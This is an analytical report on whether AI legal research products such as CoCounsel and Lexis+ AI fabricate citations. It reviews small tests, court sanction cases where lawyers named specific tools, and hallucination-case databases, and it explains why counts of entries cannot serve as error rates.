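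The false reference had no link, and Perrin found that every case or statute the product did link was real. This is consistent with LexisNexis's narrow promise about linked citations. The false reference still shows that a product sold as grounded in a legal database could give a user an invented authority. The error came from a drafting request, for which the software may not have searched for law at all. When Perrin repeated the request, the product declined it as unavailable.

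Perrin also asked about the test for causation in criminal law. The answer linked to real cases but confused criminal law with tort law, which covers civil wrongs, and got the test wrong. By late October the product had mostly stopped confusing the two, but it still cited lower-court decisions rather than the leading Supreme Court ones. When asked for a shorter summary of one case, it returned the headnote of a different one.

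Legal IT Insider's *Professor Perrin and Lexis+ AI* counts three prompts in Perrin's review, excluding repeats. LexisNexis replied that Perrin had not contacted it and that it welcomed suggestions for improving the product, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Canada Prof Blasts Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis Fires Back* (2024). Three prompts can disprove a claim that an error never occurs, but they are too few to measure how often it occurs.

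In National Magazine's *What made-in-Canada legal AI can and can't do well*, another Canadian reviewer describes asking Lexis+ AI about a search at a police station. It returned five cases containing the words "station" and "backpack", but none involved a search at the station. The reviewer concluded that the tool was running a keyword search and not reading the cases. That is a guess based on one answer, but returning irrelevant cases is a familiar retrieval failure.

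In February 2025, law librarians in Southern California compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and Vincent AI on three questions. All three gave the correct ten-day deadline in a question about federal appeals and identified the right standard for appeals over class actions in California. LawSites' *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) reports that Lexis+ AI did not mention a rule requiring some of those appeals to be filed immediately, which one of the librarians considered important.

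The products gave different answers on whether employees can sue under a 2024 California law on leave after a reproductive loss. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw answered that there was no explicit right to sue. Vincent answered that employees could sue, based on a regulation the others had missed and what one librarian called "an arguable assumption". The librarians did not call either answer wrong, which illustrates how hard it can be to grade legal answers as simply right or hallucinated.

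LawSites mentions no invented cases in the nine answers. Even if there were none, a tool that invents a case in a quarter of its answers would have about a 7% chance of giving nine answers without one. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 answers in a row without an invented case, far more than any of these small tests had.

LLRX's review also lists a 2025 comparison by Bakht Munir and colleagues of 2024 versions of Lexis+ AI and other products. LLRX reports that hallucinations multiplied when prompts contained false premises, but doesn't give a hallucination rate for Lexis+ AI or the number of questions.

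### Why current products lack an independent audit

There appears to be no published independent audit of general case law research in CoCounsel Legal (including its Deep Research feature), Lexis+ with Protégé or the current version of Vincent. Harvey may have had some outside testing. An anonymous forum post, *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*, says that Harvey scored 7.8% on a Singapore benchmark, about the same as the local research tool LawNet AI, while the top general model scored 39.2%. The post does not explain the questions or the grading, so these scores are not a sound basis for judging Harvey or LawNet AI.

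*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reviews New York's rules and guidance on AI in legal work. Under the state's model court rule, users should understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", but the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. Williams, who works for the state's courts, argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Existing studies mostly cover how often errors occur, for one version of a product at one time.

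Legal research products are much harder to test than general-purpose models, largely because researchers have limited access to them. Researchers can send general-purpose models hundreds of questions automatically. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* (2026), updated in October, ranks these models on 262 questions about U.S. immigration law but includes no legal research products. The Stanford team had to paste its questions into the research products by hand in 2024, and Vals depended on access that the vendors granted and later revoked. Afane and colleagues could not see which statutes the products searched, so they often couldn't tell whether a law was missing from the database or the software had failed to find it.

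The best-documented contractual obstacle is in Vals's terms, which let a vendor withdraw its results before publication. Subscription contracts might also discourage customers from testing products or publishing what they find, but none of these studies describes such a clause, so it is unclear how much these contracts deter the law schools and firms that already pay for access.

Grading is also expensive. The Vals study compared four products and a group of lawyers on about 200 questions, with two graders per response, so it needed around 2,000 separate gradings by people with legal training. In a study designed to measure fabrications, graders would also have to look up every citation, including those in otherwise correct answers. The vendor might well change the model before they finished.

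Vendors have the access and money to run such tests, and Thomson Reuters has run some. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes experienced attorneys reviewing CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks from the company's own benchmark. This review reflects the current product much more closely than anything outsiders have published. But the company chose the tasks, and even if CoCounsel invented no cases in all 50, the true rate could still be as high as one task in 17.

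## Court cases in which lawyers named a legal research product

When a judge finds a false citation and demands an explanation, the lawyer sometimes names Westlaw, Lexis or another legal research product. The resulting rulings are useful because they concern work for real clients, and because vendors can't control what their customers file in court, though they can keep their products out of a benchmark. But the main issue is usually whether the lawyer checked the citation, and a judge can decide that without finding out which program wrote it.

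### How strongly a ruling ties an error to a product

A saved copy of the prompt and the answer would be the best evidence of where a false citation came from. The courts discussed here seem to have managed without one. They had evidence of four kinds, listed here from strongest to weakest:

- A court finding, or a physical trace of the software. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), the name of the file pointed to CoCounsel, and the lawyer then confirmed it.
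- An admission that names one tool. In *Hill v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal., 2025), a lawyer swore that she had used CoCounsel. *Gonzalez*, *Chaney* and three cases from abroad also belong here.
- An admission that names several tools. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), a lawyer had used two Thomson Reuters products and Google's Gemini, and didn't know which of them had gone wrong, if any. *Iovino* is similar.
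- An accusation that the court disbelieves. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a lawyer blamed LexisNexis and the judge rejected the claim. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the judges disbelieved most of a lawyer's account but left open whether a legal AI product was involved.

These admissions need some caution, because a lawyer who has to confess to using AI looks less careless if he names a respected paid product than if he names a free chatbot. But a lawyer caught lying about the source can expect a heavier penalty than one who made an honest mistake, so most of these admissions are probably sincere. A sincere lawyer can still be confused about which tool he used. In a ruling published by the New York State Unified Court System, a lawyer named Chinweze said he had used "West Law supported by Google Co-Pilot". Copilot is a Microsoft product, so it is unclear what he used.

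### *United States v. Farris*

John Farris pleaded guilty to federal charges in Kentucky. The trial judge applied a sentencing enhancement under the federal Sentencing Guidelines because Farris had played a leading role in drug trafficking. Farris appealed to the Sixth Circuit, which let his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, continue to represent him. Howe filed the main brief on October 21, 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Westlaw CoCounsel Reportedly Generated False Legal Quotations in United States v. Farris* (2026), and later filed a reply.

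The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". Thomson Reuters calls a preset task in CoCounsel a "skill", so Howe had apparently filed the document under the title the software gave it. The judges then checked the citations and found three false quotations and two misdescribed rulings.

| Authority | What the main brief claimed | What the judges found |
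|---|---|---|
| Official commentary on the Guidelines | It states that merely being present at an offense, or knowing about it, does not make someone a participant | The quoted words are not there |
| *United States v. Washington* (2013) | The court reversed an enhancement, writing that "simply facilitating the offense" was not enough | The court upheld the enhancement and did not write those words |
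| *United States v. Anthony* (2002) | The court vacated an enhancement for lack of evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone | The court vacated it over a counting method that had no bearing on Farris's appeal. The defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor, and the quoted words are not there |

The reply brief repeated the quotations from *Washington* and *Anthony*. The judges looked for similar wording in other relevant authorities and found none, so Howe did not seem to have attached a real quotation to the wrong case. All the errors also helped Farris, while an ordinary copying mistake is about as likely to hurt a client as to help. A language model completing a persuasive brief might well produce the rulings and quotations a defense lawyer would hope to find.

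On February 23, 2026, the court issued a show-cause order, which requires a person to explain why they should not be sanctioned. Howe had to supply a copy of every cited authority from Westlaw or Lexis. He also had to explain who wrote the briefs, whether they had used generative AI and how they had checked the citations.

Howe responded that he had told a staff member to upload documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. He then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file, and followed the same process for the reply brief. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he had not used it this way for an appeals brief before. He conceded that AI had produced all three quotations, that the briefs misrepresented both cases, and that he had not properly checked the draft.

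In its opinion of April 3, 2026, the court did not fine Howe, but it refused to pay him for his work on the appeal and removed him from the case. It also referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline and sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association. Farris, who was not at fault, had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefs again.

Citing the Stanford audit, the judges warned lawyers to learn how a technology can go wrong before using it, even when it is "sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". The audit reasonably supports a general warning, but it tested research tools, while Howe had used CoCounsel to draft a brief from uploaded files.

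*Farris* is the best-documented American case against a major vendor's product, because the file name and Howe's admission support each other. The evidence is incomplete, since the court had no record of what CoCounsel wrote before Howe spent six hours editing it, and the opinion does not mention any statement from Thomson Reuters. But Howe named no other AI tool and had little to gain by taking the blame for errors he could have called typing mistakes.

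The judges pointed out that Howe's briefs cited real authorities, not fictitious cases, but said this did not excuse him. Links to *Washington* and *Anthony* would have opened the correct opinions.

It is also unclear whether CoCounsel searched Westlaw's case law. The names of the two cases might have come from such a search, from the trial court documents or from the model's training data. If they came from the trial court documents, the model may never have had either opinion in its prompt, which would help explain why it made up the quotations. UNC Law Library classifies *Farris* as hallucination by a retrieval-based system. That description fits the product as Thomson Reuters sells it, but nobody has shown that the retrieval part was running.

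### *Hill v. Workday* and other admissions about one tool

*Hill* comes closer to testing the vendors' narrow promise, because the lawyers cited a case that does not exist. Anthony Hill, a former in-house lawyer at Workday, was suing the company for discrimination. In July 2025 his lawyers filed a letter about a dispute over what evidence each side must hand over in discovery. They cited *South Pointe Wholesale, Inc. v. Vilardi* as a 2017 decision of a federal court in New York, but Magistrate Judge Peter Kang could not find it. The lawyers also misrepresented a real Texas decision, *Mir v. L-3 Communications*.

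Katherine Cervantes, who signed the letter, said in a written declaration that she had cited the wrong case by accident, and implied that Westlaw's tool for copying citations might have malfunctioned. At a hearing in August, she testified that she had used CoCounsel, which her firm had recently acquired, to help draft the letter. She suggested that something had gone wrong when she pasted the citation into Word. She had asked a paralegal to review the citations, but had not looked at this one herself.

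Kang considered a copying glitch "highly improbable". The docket number, court, date and Westlaw number did not match one another, and he called the result a "Frankensteinian legal citation" with the hallmarks of an AI hallucination. He also doubted a glitch partly because of Westlaw's claims about its tools' accuracy. Those claims are equally a reason to doubt that CoCounsel invented the citation, but he did not pursue the point. He wrote that he did not need to decide whether the citation came from CoCounsel, another AI tool or a pasting error, because Cervantes should have checked it in any case.

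The citation may also refer to a real decision. Cervantes said she had meant a Kentucky federal decision from September 2017 with the same party names, and attached a copy. If that was the source, the citation got almost every detail wrong except the case name. The judge treated the cited case as nonexistent, which was reasonable for a reader who had only the letter. But a garbled reference to a real decision undermines the idea of a closed corpus less than a case with no counterpart in the database would.

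Kang went slightly further in his second order, *Hill v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal., 2026), which dealt with Cervantes's supervisor, Lenden Webb. He wrote that the fake citation was "caused in part by use of AI" and referred to Cervantes's use of "the AI tool which led to the errors here", which can only mean CoCounsel. However, the order describes no new technical evidence, and the remark comes in a discussion of whether Webb had supervised her. *Hill* therefore contains a strong admission about one tool, which the judge later appeared to accept, but he never made a considered finding about the source of the fake citation.

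Webb told the court that he had read Thomson Reuters' disclaimer about CoCounsel's accuracy, but that a sales representative had said there was "no way" the program could hallucinate. The order gives only his side of the conversation. If he remembered it correctly, the salesperson promised far more than the company would put in writing by 2025. Charlotin suspected this pattern when he studied vendors' marketing.

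Kang publicly admonished Cervantes and ordered her to take at least four hours of legal education. He fined Webb $1,001 and ordered him to do similar training. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026), the fine was unusual because it was mainly for failing to oversee another lawyer. Webb told the outlet that his firm's progress "isn't without the hiccups of issues such as a hallucinated citation". His firm now checks citations with separate software, Clearbrief, and its staff read the cited cases.

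Cervantes presumably used an earlier version of CoCounsel than the one Kang described. He quoted Thomson Reuters' marketing for CoCounsel Legal, which the company launched in August 2025, after she had filed the letter. Kang's orders also do not establish whether the feature she used searched Westlaw, as a research tool would, or mainly drafted text.

In an earlier case, *Gonzalez v. Texas Taxpayers and Research Association*, decided in January 2025, a lawyer admitted preparing a brief with "Lexis Nexis's AI citation generator", as Foss and Wells report in *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court*. The brief contained hallucinated cases. The lawyer's phrase doesn't make clear which LexisNexis product was used. It is not the name of Lexis+ AI or Protégé, the company's main generative products at the time, and could loosely describe either of them or a feature that only formats citations.

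Charlotin's database of hallucination cases lists fabricated cases in *Hill* and in *Chaney v. Transdev*, where the product named is LexisNexis's Protégé. A listing is a good reason to investigate a product, but it doesn't establish that the product wrote the citations. On that evidence, *Chaney* should rank no higher than an admission.

### *Lacey v. State Farm* and other mixed sources

Even a lawyer's frank admission may provide little evidence about any one tool if the lawyer used several. In *Lacey*, an insurance dispute in Los Angeles, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a ten-page brief in April 2025 arguing that State Farm should hand over internal documents. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way. Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to manage the dispute, found that at least two cited authorities did not exist.

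Trent Copeland, a partner at the firm Ellis George, took responsibility. He had been preparing for another trial and had used AI to outline the argument. He believed he had started with CoCounsel, which he had recently seen at a training session, and Westlaw's AI tool. He had then briefly searched the internet with Gemini. He sent the outline to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI, and they used it to write the brief without checking his citations.

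Copeland said he didn't know whether one of the tools had returned false information or he had made mistakes while copying his research into his notes. Wilner accepted that AI was the source of the problem but made no finding about which product. His description of the errors, together with the lawyers' own corrections, includes every type:

- Two cases, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana* and *Booth v. Allstate*, appeared not to exist.
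- The brief quoted *National Steel Products v. Superior Court*, a real decision, for a long sentence that strongly supported the plaintiff and is not in the opinion.
- Several other real cases came with inaccurate quotations, although the lawyers maintained that most of the legal points were right.
- Some page references were wrong, which Wilner considered a mild error.

There is weak evidence that Gemini produced at least one of the two invented cases, *Booth*. The brief cited *Booth* for the rule that an insurer can't use legal privilege to hide evidence of bad faith, and Copeland said he had used Gemini to look for cases about insurers defending bad-faith claims. But the whole lawsuit was about an insurer's alleged bad faith, so he may have asked the other tools similar questions. Counting *Lacey* as a CoCounsel or Westlaw fabrication is therefore a guess, as is blaming Gemini alone.

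After Wilner told the lawyers he could not verify two of the citations, they quickly filed a new version of the brief without those two errors, but it still contained about half a dozen others and did not mention AI. Wilner wrote that the original brief had persuaded him, or at least interested him, until he looked up the cases. He threw out the plaintiff's briefs on the issue, denied her request for documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He did not penalize the individual lawyers.

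Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, said the firm blocked access to tools such as CoCounsel until its lawyers had completed training on them. The policy applied to the firm's own software and did not cover an outline that another firm sent by email.

Other lawyers' accounts are even less clear. In *Iovino Response to Show Cause Order*, a plaintiff's lawyers attributed their mistakes to generative AI in paid subscriptions "including Westlaw" and to a Lexis add-in for Microsoft Word. The other side had described the errors as "ChatGPT run amok". The filing argues against sanctions, so it should count for less than sworn testimony that a judge has examined. The word "including" also means the lawyers may have used tools they did not name.

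In *Integrity Investment Fund v. Raoul*, the plaintiffs asked to correct a complaint after somebody pointed out that one of its cases could not be found. According to Matuszak's post *AI Hallucination*, which quotes the court's account, their lawyer denied using any "Chat GPT-type program". He said that he and a colleague had used Lexis, and that an assistant had used "LEXIS+ Document Analysis or Brief Analysis or one of their similar products", though he was not sure which. Judging by their names, these tools probably review existing documents, so they would be an odd source for an invented case. The court called the error inexplicable. The post's headline emphasizes that the team used a reputable database, but the quoted passage contains no finding that the database was to blame.

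Lawyers may also name a legal product as the tool that failed to catch errors. In a federal case in Washington, D.C., involving Athena Construction Group, a lawyer named Glenn Ellis cited nine cases in a short brief. According to the court's order, he cited four for false propositions and four with fabricated quotations, and the ninth did not exist. Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* reports that Ellis suspected the writing aids Grammarly and ProWritingAid had inserted errors that Lexis+ AI then failed to catch. He did not accuse Lexis+ AI of inventing anything. He said some of the errors were quotation marks around passages he had meant to paraphrase. A writing aid could plausibly add quotation marks, but it is harder to see how one would add a nonexistent case.

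### *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*: a judge rejects the blame put on Lexis

Tricia Lindsay, a New York lawyer, cited many nonexistent cases in two briefs opposing motions to dismiss her client's lawsuit. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (Volokh, 2026), published in Reason, includes a long extract from the judge's April 29, 2026 ruling.

Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein used an unusually strict definition of a fabricated citation. He counted a citation only if he could not find the case by name, or if the case was not at the cited location and had nothing to do with the point it was cited for. He left out real cases with the wrong volume or page number, real citations with the wrong case name, and real cases whose rulings Lindsay had completely mischaracterized. He still described seven examples, and Lindsay acknowledged that eleven citations were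 inaccurate.

Lindsay's explanation changed. She first said that she relied on "established legal research platforms", without naming any, and that she manually checked citations against the primary sources. Gorenstein thought the claim about checking was obviously false, because a check would have exposed the fakes at once. She named LexisNexis only later, when she said that she routinely used its "AI-driven features" and that the citations "may very well have been generated by the Lexis Nexis software".

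The judge rejected this because Lindsay had not said which features she used or how they had supplied any of the citations, and she had given no example of LexisNexis's AI features producing a fake. He concluded that either a person had deliberately made up the cases or an AI system had. Since Lindsay denied any human help, he found that she had used an AI program, which he did not name.

*Fogarty* should therefore not count as a LexisNexis fabrication, even though Charlotin's database lists fabricated cases in it and the lawyer blamed LexisNexis. But the ruling does not clear the company's products either. When Gorenstein wrote that there was no evidence that any established platform generates fabricated citations, he was describing what Lindsay had put before him. She could have pointed to Perrin's test, for example, in which the Canadian version of Lexis+ AI referred to a nonexistent section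 of legislation. That would not have proved where her own citations came from, but it would have made her claim less far-fetched.

Two months after Judge Gorenstein's first show-cause order, she filed an appeals brief with two more fabricated citations. In October 2025 she filed another document in which opposing counsel identified eight suspect citations, and Gorenstein agreed that some were completely fabricated. He fined her $2,500 and ordered her to send the ruling to her client and to the judge in each of her pending cases.

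### *Fletcher v. Experian*: six databases and no clear source

Heather Hersh, a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, named products only after the court pressed her. She had filed a reply brief in the Fifth Circuit in an appeal over sanctions against another lawyer at her firm. The court's opinion (Elrod, 2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in the brief.

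None of the 21 errors was an invented case. Fifteen of the quotations were attributed to real decisions, four of them to the same Supreme Court case, *Fox v. Vice*. The remaining one was falsely attributed to an opponent, the lender Bridgecrest, as a concession in its brief. As in *Farris*, one real decision was described as the opposite of what the court had decided. Hersh wrote that *Lewis v. Brown & Root* had reversed a sanctions award, when the court had affirmed it.

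Hersh first told the judges that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When they asked which ones, she named Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex, and said she had mistaken paraphrased summaries for the courts' own words. Google Scholar doesn't provide summaries, and the judges found none of the false quotations in those on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw.

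The judges described the two remaining products, Casetext and vLex, as generative AI products but did not decide whether either had written the quotations. They reasoned that even if one had, Hersh's answer was misleading, because an AI-generated sentence is not a publicly available version of a case. They found that she had used generative AI to draft much or all of the brief and had failed to check it. They did not believe her claim that she had used AI only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs.

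*Fletcher* is poor evidence about Casetext or vLex because Hersh did not say that either product's AI had written the quotations. She may have named them because they are well-known places to read cases. The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been honest.

In the same opinion, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that hallucinations now often take the form of false quotations from real cases or false statements about them, and less often of fake cases, which are easier to recognize. *Farris* and *Fletcher* fit that description, but lawyers in *Hill*, *Lacey* and *Fogarty* were still citing nonexistent cases in 2025. If Elrod is right about the trend, checking a database to see whether a cited case exists will catch a shrinking share of hallucinations.

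### Cases in Australia, Canada and South Africa

Lawyers outside the United States have also blamed specialist products. In *Dayal*, a 2024 family law case in Australia, a solicitor gave the judge a list of authorities that the court could not find. He said he had produced the list with an AI feature in LEAP, practice management software for law firms, and had not checked it. The court referred him to Victoria's legal regulator, which barred him in 2025 from running his own practice.

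In *Hussein*, a 2025 immigration case, a lawyer cited nonexistent decisions to Canada's Federal Court and eventually explained that they came from Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration lawyers. The court ordered the lawyer to pay costs of 100 Canadian dollars.

*Northbound Processing*, a 2025 licensing dispute in a South African High Court, is the most relevant of the three cases to the closed-corpus argument. The lawyers cited nonexistent cases and said they had used Legal Genius, a subscription product marketed as trained exclusively on South African judgments and legislation. The judge referred them to the profession's regulator.

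If that claim was accurate, the case illustrates why training a model on genuine law is not enough to prevent fabricated citations, though it is weak evidence about tools that search a database. But few small vendors would train a language model from scratch on one country's law, so Legal Genius may have been a general model with some extra training or a searchable collection attached.

All three cases rest on admissions about one tool. They are good evidence that lawyers trusted these products too much, and fairly good evidence that the products supplied the false citations. They provide no direct evidence about Westlaw or Lexis, whose owners have much larger collections and more money to spend on checking.

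### Whether the tools were confined to a database

For most of these cases, nobody has established whether the software was answering from a closed collection when the error occurred.

| Case | Product named | Invented authority? | Confined to a legal database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farris* | CoCounsel | No | Unclear. It drafted from uploaded court documents |
| *Hill* | CoCounsel | Yes, though a real case has the same name | Unclear. The judge did not identify the feature |
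| *Gonzalez* | A LexisNexis "AI citation generator" | Yes | Unclear. The product itself is uncertain |
| *Chaney* | Protégé | Yes | Unclear. Protégé can also use a customer's files |
| *Lacey* | CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision, Gemini | Yes, at least two | Not Gemini. Unclear for the others |
| *Fogarty* | Unspecified LexisNexis AI features | Yes | The judge rejected the claim that Lexis was the source |
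| *Fletcher* | Casetext, vLex and four free services | No | Unclear. The judges did not identify the AI program |
| *Dayal* | LEAP | Yes | Not established |
| *Hussein* | Visto.ai | Yes | Not established |
| *Northbound Processing* | Legal Genius | Yes | The product claimed training only on South African law |

None of these cases proves that a tool restricted to a database invented a case. *Hill* comes closest among the cases involving large vendors' products, and only a little more information would settle the question. Kang's standing order requires lawyers who use AI to keep records, such as their prompts, that show they complied with his rules. A record of Cervantes's session would probably have shown whether CoCounsel produced the *South Pointe* citation, whether the citation had a link, and whether the software had searched Westlaw, but he cited no such record.

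Vendors could often explain what their software had done, but they had no part in the American disputes. The judges in *Farris*, *Hill* and *Fletcher* cited Thomson Reuters only through its press releases and marketing, and none of the three opinions includes an explanation from the company.

LexisNexis has given only a general answer, in a marketing post of May 22, 2025 that was not a response to *Gonzalez*, *Chaney* or *Fogarty*. The company blamed recent courtroom embarrassments on consumer-grade AI and on tools with unclear sources or limited legal grounding, and said that Protégé does not generate answers from the open web (LexisNexis, 2025). That would rule out one source of fake cases, but it doesn't address what the model may add from its training data.

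## What counts of court cases can and cannot show

Individual rulings rarely establish which product generated a false citation, so lawyers, vendors and journalists often cite totals instead. Most of these come from Charlotin's database, which he began in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on hallucinations in legal work. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database had grown to 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The total is useful evidence of how often courts deal with the problem, but it provides very little evidence about which tools cause it.

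### What gets into the database

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discusses a party's use of AI more than in passing. The court must normally have found, or at least implied, that the party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which a court discussed alleged AI use without confirming it, which he calls a judgment call. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. According to Robert, the database's coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

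A false citation is therefore counted only if someone notices it, the judge writes about it and suspects AI, and the decision reaches Charlotin. Invented cases that both the opposing lawyer and the judge miss are not counted.

Not every entry in Charlotin's list is a sanction. Of the 50 entries he listed for January 9–23, 2026, 21 record a warning and nine record no outcome. In one, *Gharavi v. Google*, the judge refused to sanction a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case, finding that the error was inadvertent and came from relying on Bloomberg Law. Charlotin's summary mentions no AI feature, so it is unclear whether AI was involved.

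Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom. It reached 100 entries in October 2026, but Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a case's inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI.

The legal publishers' lists provide a rough check on Charlotin's American total. The counts below come from UNC Law Library and date from early June 2026.

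| List | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, U.S. entries | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis opinions with a warning | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw opinions with a warning | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The federal counts are fairly close, which suggests that Charlotin isn't missing or inventing large numbers of federal cases. Most of the difference is in state courts, perhaps because people send him orders that the publishers don't carry. UNC Law Library does not report how many decisions appear on all three lists. The Lexis and Westlaw figures count opinions in each database that discuss suspect citations, whatever software produced those citations, not hallucinations by the companies' AI products.

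### Rapid growth, then an apparent fall

The worldwide total more than tripled in under a year. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 in late December 2025, with roughly 90% of the decisions written that year. Charlotin's own page listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026, and 2,184 on October 10, of which 1,492 were in the United States.

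Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the public data file on October 12. It counted 885 American entries for pro se litigants (people without a lawyer) and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyer entries break down by year as follows:

- 2023: 4
- 2024: 14
- 2025: 207
- 2026, to early October: 361

These numbers add up to 586, and Vaquill notes that one row in the file has no date. They are reasonably consistent with other counts. UNC Law Library found about the same 60/40 split between pro se litigants and lawyers in June. An earlier analysis of the database, Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, found nine American cases of all kinds in 2023 and 34 in 2024, which is compatible with Vaquill's counts of 4 and 14 for lawyers.

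The number of new cases seems to have fallen recently. In April 2026, Charlotin still said that the rate was increasing, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). In late November, Robert reported 462 cases worldwide for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. He also told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

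Some of this decline is probably due to a delay in finding cases. Subtracting the four quarterly figures from 2,334 leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, but the database had only about 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have added about 230 of the older decisions later. If he finds 2026 decisions at a similar pace, the counts for the third and fourth quarters will be considerably higher in a few months.

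The evidence on whether better models explain the fall is mixed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations in the results. It counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match the volume and page. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also wrote more citations per document.

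The experiment is a reason not to assume that each new model invents fewer cases than the last, although OpenAI has released much stronger models since then and Charlotin may be right about them. The experiment also had a known number of citations from each model, which no count of court cases has.

### Which lawyers and firms appear

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn used the database to find out who was submitting these filings. She took the American cases involving lawyers or paralegals up to October 7, 2025, and removed a duplicate and two cases that actually involved pro se litigants, which left 114. She read the court orders, searched dockets where the orders didn't identify the lawyer, and looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved several firms, so her sample had 129 firms, including two government offices.

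Half of these (65) were lawyers practicing alone, and another 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Together they made up 90% of the sample. Only two firms, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer responsible represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%, and the rest fit neither label. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one whom courts criticized in four cases within 30 days.

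Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a solo or small practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff. That describes her sample well, but it does not show that lawyers in small firms make these errors more often, because she had no figures for how many AI-assisted briefs firms of each size file. Large firms may also have associates and librarians who catch invented cases before anyone files them. If large firms are the heaviest users of expensive research products, those products will seldom appear in court decisions even if they make as many mistakes as a chatbot.

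### The tool field

For most American entries involving lawyers, the database does not identify the software. Vaquill counted the following among the 587:

| What the tool field contains | Entries |
|---|---|
| "Implied" | 321 |
| "Unidentified" | 145 |
| A named tool | 117 |

Charlotin told Burton that "Implied" means the court suspected AI but nobody admitted using it. According to Burton, the party in the "Unidentified" cases admitted using AI without naming the tool. A few of the 587 entries fit none of the three rows.

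About 57 of the 117 named tools are ChatGPT or another GPT model. Claude appears in 14 entries, Copilot in six, Gemini in five and Perplexity in three. Roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis, depending on what counts as a legal product. Some entries name more than one tool.

Pfefferkorn's older sample has a similar pattern. A tool was named in 34 of her 114 cases, with ChatGPT in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six, LexisNexis's in three and CoCounsel in one. The line between legal and general tools can be blurry. She counted Ghostwriter Legal, an app powered by ChatGPT, as ChatGPT, though another researcher could reasonably have counted it as a legal product. Even a product sold to lawyers may not be a closed-corpus tool.

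The Digital Journal news summary *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) states that the people caught were most often using chatbots. This is probably true, especially of pro se litigants, who rarely have access to a paid legal database. For lawyers, though, the data show only that ChatGPT is the tool courts and lawyers name most often.

### Why these shares are not error rates

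It is tempting to compare the 57 entries for ChatGPT with the 30 to 40 for legal products and conclude that ChatGPT is somewhat worse. A vendor could make the same comparison to defend its product, and a critic could point to the 30 to 40 entries as proof that legal products are nearly as bad. Neither conclusion follows, because the number of entries for a tool depends on four things:

> entries = filings made with the tool × share with a false citation × share that a court discusses × share in which someone names the tool

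Only the left-hand side of the equation is known. A lawyer choosing a product wants to know the second quantity on the right, but can't calculate it without the other three.

The table shows how much this matters. It uses 57 entries for ChatGPT and 35 for legal products, together with invented numbers of filings.

| Assumption | ChatGPT entries per 100,000 filings | Legal product entries per 100,000 filings |
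|---|---|---|
| 500,000 filings with each | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| 1 million with ChatGPT, 200,000 with legal products | 5.7 | 17.5 |
| 200,000 with ChatGPT, 1 million with legal products | 28.5 | 3.5 |
| 500,000 with each, adjusted for tools nobody named | 76.0 | 11.7 |

The same court cases make legal products look three times as bad as ChatGPT in the second row and eight times better in the third.

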